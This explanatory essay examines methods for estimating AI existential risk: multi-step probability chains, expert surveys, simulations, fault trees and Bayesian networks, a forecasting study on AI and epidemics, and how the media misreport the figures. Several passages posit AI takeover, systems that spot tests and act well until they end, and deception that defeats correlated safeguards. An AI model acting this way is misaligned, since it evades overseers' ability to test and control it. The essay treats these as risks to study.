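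Splitting the risk into parts also lets people update one part when they learn something new. After five years of rapid AI progress, Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility looks low. Replacing it with 100% and keeping his other figures raises the total to 7.9%. This is only a first approximation, because earlier arrival leaves less time to make the systems safe, which should raise some of the later figures.

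Researchers can also look for evidence on each part. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to related claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Experimenters can test that claim on present models, which they cannot do for "AI will disempower humanity by 2070".

### The case against splitting

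The simplest objection is that every added step lowers the product. Many people are reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely. If someone like that estimates ten steps, the product can't exceed 35%, even if they consider catastrophe almost certain. With three steps, it could reach 73%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

People also tend to understate conditional probabilities, because they don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. A person who is asked whether AI systems will disempower humanity may think of today's world, with its cautious companies and working regulators. But the question assumes that companies have already deployed dangerous systems and that governments have failed to prevent $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Institutions that have failed that badly are more likely to fail again, so an estimate based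 on today's institutions may be too low.

The third complaint is that a chain follows only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges that catastrophe could also come from power-seeking systems that don't meet the definition, or that people build out of curiosity without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes caused by people who use AI to seize power. Eli Lifland, one of the reviewers, gave 30% for Carlsmith's chain but 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) likewise say that their analysis of AI takeover omits accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk is higher.

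Soares argued that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If it took four successes, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of survival would be 41%. The choice of which outcome to split into steps can therefore raise or lower the estimate. Carlsmith reworded the six steps in positive terms ("there won't be strong incentives") and still got about 5%. But this was the same chain with each answer subtracted from 100%, so it tested the effect of the wording, not the structure.

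Carlsmith replies to critics that asking directly for the overall probability has its own bias, because it can hide how many things must happen for a disaster to occur. Some disasters do need many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

I find both sides persuasive about the other's weakness, which is a reason to use both methods.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. According to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether their multiplied figure differed significantly from the probability they would have given without breaking the risk into steps, and in which direction.

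A team can build this check into its survey:

- Ask a random half of the panel for the total before the steps, and the other half afterwards. If the totals differ, the order is influencing them.
- Show each expert the product of their steps beside their direct estimate, and ask them to explain the gap.
- Ask separately for the probability of catastrophe by routes outside the chain.
- Repeat the exercise with fewer steps. Carlsmith's three-step version used 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%, though someone who already has a total in mind can easily reproduce it.

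Suppose the probabilities an expert gives for each step multiply to 5%, but their direct estimate is 20%. They might attribute 6 percentage points of the gap to other routes, then notice that they had estimated one step without assuming the earlier ones had happened. If correcting that step doubles the product to 10%, the new total is about 16%. The team should keep both the original and reconciled figures, because an expert may adjust the steps until they match their original direct estimate.

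### The averaging trap

Two experts each forecast three steps. The pessimist gives 90% for every step and the optimist gives 10%. Multiplying each expert's three answers gives 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. If the team instead averages the experts' answers to each step first, it gets 50% for each, and the product is 12.5%.

The lower figure, 12.5%, is right only if being right about one step has no bearing on who is right about the next. It is too low if one of the two experts understands the problem better overall. They deserve equal weight at first, but if the first step comes true, the evidence favours the pessimist by 9 to 1, so the pooled forecast for the next step should be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. If that step comes true too, the odds are 81 to 1 and the next forecast should be 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%, the same as averaging the totals.

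The same arithmetic applies to one person who can't decide between the two views. They should answer 50%, 82% and 89%. If they answer 50% each time, they ignore what they would learn from the earlier steps, and their overall probability is about a third of what it should be.

The order of averaging and multiplying changes the results from real panels. For the nine reviewers in the table, averaging each step and then multiplying gives 5.6%, but multiplying each reviewer's own figures and then averaging gives 11.2%. The superforecasters' medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, although the median of their totals was 1%. The team should therefore calculate each expert's total before pooling the totals.

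### Simulation and "Dissolving AI risk"

Experts are usually unsure of their figures for each step, so a team may ask for ranges and run a simulation. The computer draws a value for every step, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how far the total could vary and which step contributes most to the variation.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (also posted under the name Froolow), Bates used a simulation to argue that the risk is probably lower than most people in the field think. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Each run of the simulation picked a respondent's answer at random for each step, so a single run could combine different people's answers. About half of the 5,000 runs gave a risk below 3%, while about one in 20 gave 50% or more.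 Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

The low results come from multiplying the draws together. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and even a draw of 100% on the next step can't raise it. One very low answer is enough to make the total small, however high the others are.

Critics in the comments objected to mixing answers from different people. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about others, and random mixing breaks that link. In reply, Bates kept each respondent's answers together, and the mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates had found only modest correlations between the steps and considered the conclusion robust, but this is a large change. (Missing answers may explain some of it.)

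The other main objection was to Bates's headline statistic, the geometric mean of odds, which gave 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the same runs was about 9.6%, and it is the better guide to whether a safeguard is worth paying for. So two choices by the analyst, rather than evidence about AI, account for most of the difference between 17.3% and 1.6%.

Bates argues more convincingly that the spread can guide research. One of the steps that best separated low-risk runs from high-risk ones was whether power-seeking AI could go on to disempower everyone. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most sharply about that step, leaving aside the reviewers at the extremes. A better simulation would first pick a respondent, then draw every step from that person's answers.

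### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree can include several routes to catastrophe. It starts from the catastrophe and works back to the causes through AND gates, where all the causes must occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. Suppose a panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% from an AI takeover, 3% from deliberate misuse and 1% from an accident. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99, or 7.8%, nearly twice the figure for takeover alone.

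Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's ASI-PATH model, published in 2017, uses a fault tree to show how an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and where people could intervene. The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risk) maps the assumptions behind different arguments about AI and how they depend on one another, which helps people find the source of a disagreement. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's premises into an interactive probabilistic model with a similar aim.

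Dependence between causes can matter more than the individual probabilities. Suppose an ASI project has two safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If instead there is a 10% chance that the AI is good enough at deception to defeat each safeguard 91% of the time, and otherwise each fails only 1% of the time, each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, but both fail 8.3% of the time (0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01²).

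A Bayesian network represents this with arrows from "the AI is deceptive" to both safeguards. Experts then give a probability for each safeguard with and without deception. The number of questions doubles with each yes-or-no cause, so an event with ten causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. At a minute each, that takes about 17 hours. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

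*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods, mainly for AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons but also for some forms of loss of control. The experts did not agree on which model structure suits which risk. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, although an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. The number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten parameters, so the participants saw a good case for simpler models. Many models also cover only a few scenarios, so they may give a lower bound on the risk.

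Several problems with elicitation remain unsolved. Few people know both AI and the relevant field well, and it is unclear whether superforecasters can replace them on technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one stage of a cyberattack. Benchmarks measure performance under controlled conditions, so experts have to guess how a score translates into real harm. Nobody can check the final estimate against past catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models with different structures, since the same safeguard may rank best in all of them even if their estimates of the risk differ.

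Some teams already use language models as simulated experts to fill in the parameters. Workshop participants were divided about this. Studies have found that the models can give coherent, plausible estimates, sometimes close to those of human experts. They have also found that estimates differ between models and are skewed towards situations common in the training data. Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of using models to assess systems like themselves. A team that uses model estimates should test how much the total changes when it replaces them with human ones.

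### A completed case: AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers a narrower danger. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how various AI abilities and safeguards would change their answers.

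| Condition | Experts' median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop people from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, these safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. The experts did not apply them to the 1.5% figure, which comes from a different scenario.

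Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Conditional forecasts stay useful even when the forecast of timing is wrong. Anyone who trusted the experts' conditional answer could immediately raise their risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later panel didn't do this. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 superforecasters and experts, surveyed after o3's result, again gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members, but people may raise their estimates more when they imagine a milestone than when it arrives.

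That panel also forecast the results of a randomised trial that tested one step in the chain. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with the internet alone and others with language models too. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median probability of an outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

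Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built an estimate from parts, for attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model has six parameters:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus
- what share the authorities would stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
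- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti estimated that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The 90% range for the higher figure was 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers estimated a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. These six- to sevenfold increases are close to the fivefold increase in the institute's study. That is encouraging, but the events differ and Righetti also worked on that study.

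### Why superintelligence is harder to treat this way

Righetti could count science graduates and study past attacks, and experimenters could put novices in a laboratory, but nobody can run a trial to find out whether a superintelligence would escape human control. Experiments on weaker systems help with some steps of the analysis, though a more capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

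Safeguards against an ASI are also harder to treat as separate barriers than safeguards against a virus, such as DNA screening, because an ASI might study them all at once and look for ways round them. The failure of one would then be a strong sign that the others were about to fail. Experts would need to estimate that dependence without having seen a comparable system.

Answers vary most on the steps with the least evidence. Among Carlsmith's nine reviewers, the highest estimate for incentives was 4.5 times the lowest. The ratio was 190 for permanent disempowerment and 800 for the difficulty of building safe systems. Adding detail to the early steps, where data exist, would make the analysis look more rigorous but leave most of the uncertainty in the total.

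## Reporting an estimate and judging a published one

To judge an estimate, a reader needs to know who the experts were, what question they answered and how the team combined their answers. Headlines leave out much of this, so the team should put it in the summary as well as the appendix.

### What to publish

Researchers should print the exact question, with its definitions, instructions and examples, next to the result. Bouchard could spot the mistake in LEAP's three-scenario result because the Forecasting Research Institute had printed the question, but on page 104 of the report, where few readers would see it.

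The team should state how many people it invited, how many took part and how many answered each question. Journalists usually cite ESPAI's total of 2,778 respondents, but only 1,321 of them saw the general question about extinction. The team should also report results separately for each type of expert and each wording or number format.

A single average is easy to misquote. An article on Common Dreams refers to the "one-in-six chance of doom the average researcher assigns". One in six is ESPAI's mean, 16.2%, which a minority of very high answers pulls up. The median was 5%. A histogram on a logarithmic scale prevents this confusion, as does a short list of percentiles with the number of respondents who answered zero. The team should name its aggregation rule and give the results of at least one other rule.

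Readers also misinterpret confidence intervals. Saeri and colleagues report a mean of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts. The real risk could easily lie outside it, and Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

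The same article is a good model for disclosure. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. The five core researchers declare no competing interests and acknowledge that some of their co-authors, who also served on the panel, may work for organisations with a stake in AI. Reporting the results with and without those panellists would be even better.

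The team should list every departure from its plan, such as a dropped question or a definition changed between rounds. If it corrects a figure, it should keep the old one visible. It should publish the reasons panellists gave, including those of the highest and lowest forecasters. It should also release the anonymous answers, one row per person, with the analysis code, so that anyone who distrusts a mean can calculate the median.

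### The main estimates side by side

| Study | Panel | Outcome | By | Condition | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No date | None | Percentage | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same | Within 100 years | None | Percentage | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| XPT, 2022 | About 30 AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left, caused by AI | 2100 | None | Percentage, revised over four stages | Median 3% |
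| XPT, 2022 | Nearly 90 superforecasters | The same | 2100 | None | The same | Median 0.38% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years, caused by AI | 2100 | None | The same | Median 12% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | 2100 | None | The same | Median 2.13% |
| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | AI, industry, economics and policy experts | The same | 2100 | None | Percentage | Median 5% |
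| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | The same | The same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Percentage | Median 10% |
| AIRO, 2026 | Four AI models | At least 10% of humanity dead, caused by AI | 2100 | None | Probability, after a web search | Median 12.3% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 people in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | Percentage | Median 25%, mean 34% |
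| Delphi, 2025 | 34 to 163 of 272 experts per risk | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | No new safeguards | 100 points over five levels | Mean 21.5% |

The safest comparisons are within one study, such as between XPT's experts and superforecasters, or between LEAP's rapid and slow scenarios. ESPAI's two versions can also be compared fairly, because AI Impacts assigned them at random.

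The unconditional forecasts of mass death by 2100 from the XPT, LEAP and AIRO are also similar enough to compare. They cover almost the same outcome, cause and date, so most of the difference between 2%, 5% and 12% must come from who answered and when. LEAP's 5% in 2026 is less than half the XPT AI experts' 12% in 2022, but LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy researchers, while the XPT's experts had applied to join a tournament about existential risk. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

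The safety leaders' 25% can't be compared with any of these without large caveats. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders*, titotal pointed out that the same selection bias probably affects both the leaders' forecasts of risk and their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, since people who expect it to take a long time have less reason to work on safety.

The Delphi figure seems to contradict LEAP's. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from a single category of AI risk, about 70 times the 0.3% that LEAP's panel gave for AI catastrophes of every kind.

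LEAP's own answers explain most of this. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if such an event happens, experts see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, so the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%. The same panel therefore gave 0.3% and roughly 16% for almost the same period, depending on how bad the event had to be. A loss of $100 billion was also enough to qualify in the Delphi study.

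The Delphi experts still seem somewhat more worried than LEAP's. We would expect LEAP's smaller event to get the higher figure, because it requires only 50 deaths and can come from any use of AI. The Delphi result is also a mean, assumes no new safeguards and counts harms such as a global collapse of democracy. These differences may account for the rest of the gap.

### Does asking about extinction inflate concern?

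In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers argue that ESPAI's framing favours alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and Dietterich thinks almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. His objection is fair for the question with five long-run outcomes, but the general question about extinction doesn't include that assumption.

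Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Specifying a mechanism might not have lowered the answers, though. The median was 10% in the version that mentioned losing control of AI, compared with 5% in the version that gave no mechanism.

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objects that AI Impacts left out the conferences on AI ethics, whose participants may be less worried about extinction. But even if 130 more people had replied and all had said zero, the median would still be 5%, because at most about 45% of respondents answered below 5%.

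Dietterich's other criticism is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis. They didn't have to justify their numbers, and they spent a median of 16 minutes on the whole survey. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replies that it's important to know whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. ESPAI is good evidence that they do, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. None of the criticisms measures how much the framing raised the answers.

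### Are the numbers just guesses?

The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks, "why not just make up a number and call it P(doom)?" Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls a P(doom) estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many estimates only produces another baseless number. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

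In the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of extinction, so short-run accuracy is no guide to which forecasters to believe about extinction. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents show signs of being inaccurate forecasters. Reporting an estimate as "about 20%" is more honest than reporting "21.5%", because the decimal makes the estimate look like a measurement.

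But a guess is more useful with a number, because people can check the number against the speaker's other beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim also goes too far if it covers every part of the problem. Someone who has tested models for deception knows something relevant to the risk, even if they can't tell from it whether the total risk is 1% or 10%.

Researchers can slip into false precision even after warning against it. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, with no objective status. But in their discussion, they write that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", and conclude that governments and companies need to do much more. More action may well be right, but the footnote is a reason to be cautious about basing the case for it on that threshold.

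### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

The UCL team's survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand. Only about 3% named existential risk, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
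| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Karanam calls this "a clear corrective" to media hype about extinction. It does show that extinction isn't what most of these researchers think of first, but the question measures something different from ESPAI's. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and is certain misinformation will get worse could sensibly answer "misinformation".

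The answers were also spread across so many topics that each one looks minor. By the same reasoning, nearly 90% of researchers don't have malicious use as their main worry. Counting answers about alignment, control and disempowerment together with those about existential risk raises the share to as much as 8.4%, depending on how many answers fit more than one topic. Only about 4% of the people the UCL team approached replied.

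By contrast, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference can't be converted into a probability either, because people might want a slower pace for other reasons, for example to protect jobs.

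### Have panels underrated the risk?

Critics on the other side argue that experts who underestimated AI progress have probably underestimated the danger too. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics with a prize of $1 million each (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the problems about a year after the survey closed.

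The experts thought the event more likely than not, so the outcome doesn't prove them wrong. But their 60%, spread evenly over the 15 years, would come to only about 4% for the first year. Together with the misses on benchmarks, this is good evidence that most panels expected slower progress than occurred.

Someone who accepts LEAP's conditional forecasts and is now certain of rapid progress should raise their estimate of the risk of mass death from 5% to 10% by 2100, and from 0.3% to 1% by 2030. These are large increases, but they leave the experts' estimates far below 50%. To defend a figure that high, a critic has to argue that the experts are also wrong about what very capable AI would do, and their record on benchmarks is little evidence of that.

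### Auditing a headline

In January 2024, many news stories reported some version of "Experts put the chance of extinction at 5%". The figure came from ESPAI's general question.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which experts? | People who had published at leading AI venues. Few had thought a great deal about the risk |
| How many? | 1,321 answered this question. About 15% of those invited took part in the survey |
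| Did they agree on 5%? | No. It was the median, and 47% gave 10% or more |
| The chance of what? | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Caused by what? | Future AI advances |
| By when? | The question gave no date. A version with a limit of 100 years had the same median |
| On what assumption? | None |
| When did they answer? | October 2023 |

The third and fourth answers matter most. The sentence implies a consensus that didn't exist, and it drops half of the outcome. Nobody can recover a figure for extinction alone, because AI Impacts didn't ask for one. An accurate version would be:

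"In an October 2023 survey, half of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the question saw at least a 5% chance that AI would one day cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. Nearly half put it at 10% or more. About 15% of those invited took part."

A one-line summary can still be correct: "Half of AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 5% risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment."

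Readers can find other mistakes by asking the same questions. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) has a headline that continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The Delphi experts' mean probability was about one in five, which doesn't show how many of them held any particular view. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", although a purely financial loss would also count. The University of Queensland kept the "or" between deaths and financial loss in its own announcement.

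Reports can also change an estimate's dates. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote of a risk above 10% "within the next decade". The Irish Times' headline, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), puts the end date about six years too early, and Shendruk makes the same mistake while criticising the number. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%.

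A person quoting an estimate can just as easily leave out its conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two higher estimates that followed Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If someone with that view thought regulation had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, their overall estimate would be 40%.

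Specialists also make these errors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, it reported his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues write that XPT forecasters put extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants, gave 0.38%.

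### Using an estimate in a decision

A government choosing a policy may not need to know whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%. Suppose it will spend up to $5 million to save a life, and that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The costs and effects of these two policies are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Cut in the risk | Worth its cost if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of all advanced AI | $100 billion | One-tenth | 0.0025% |
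| A long halt to AI development | $100 trillion | One-half | 0.5% |

The testing is worth paying for whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%, so arguing further about the number would waste time for that decision. The halt is justified at 10% but narrowly fails at 0.4%. A government considering the halt would want to know whether the risk is above or below 0.5%, but wouldn't need to know whether it is 3% or 10%. Counting future generations would lower the thresholds for both policies, and counting the lives that AI might save would raise the threshold for the halt.

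The guess about how well a policy works can matter as much as the risk itself. If the testing removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the risk would have to be above 2.5% for the testing to be worth its cost. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that we can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change the risk, and they recommend asking for forecasts under different policies.

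Rerunning the analysis with a very different estimate also helps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI developers, first with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and then with 25%. If developers follow a common rule, the chance falls to 5.8% in the first case and 3.8% in the second. The benefit of coordination is large in both cases, but it shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the ranking of some other options changes. Below about 11.8%, the model can't reproduce one of its assumptions about racing, so its results shouldn't be applied to someone who puts the risk at full speed at 5%.

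For decisions like these, a range is usually better than a single number, provided it includes both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half of the variation across LEAP's early questions. A range that shows only the spread of best estimates leaves out the experts' own uncertainty.

Two people can accept the same forecast and still choose differently because one tolerates more risk. A team can ask about risk tolerance directly. *AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey in which 111 national security practitioners compared the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with a threshold of their own. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that for 61% of respondents, the probability had reached the threshold they would set for continuing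 to push for US leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. A team that copies this design should publish both numbers for each person, since 2% against a threshold of 1% is a very different view from 50% against a threshold of 40%.

The reasons are more useful than the number when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, or when they depend on what the reader will do. The second case arose in LEAP's ninth survey, where some experts doubted that an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to push governments into imposing safeguards first. A minister who reads only the resulting low figure may decide that no safeguards are needed, which would remove the reason the figure was low. Reading the explanation would let the minister prepare by deciding now which events would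 trigger action. Sarma and colleagues suggest making these triggers concrete, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.
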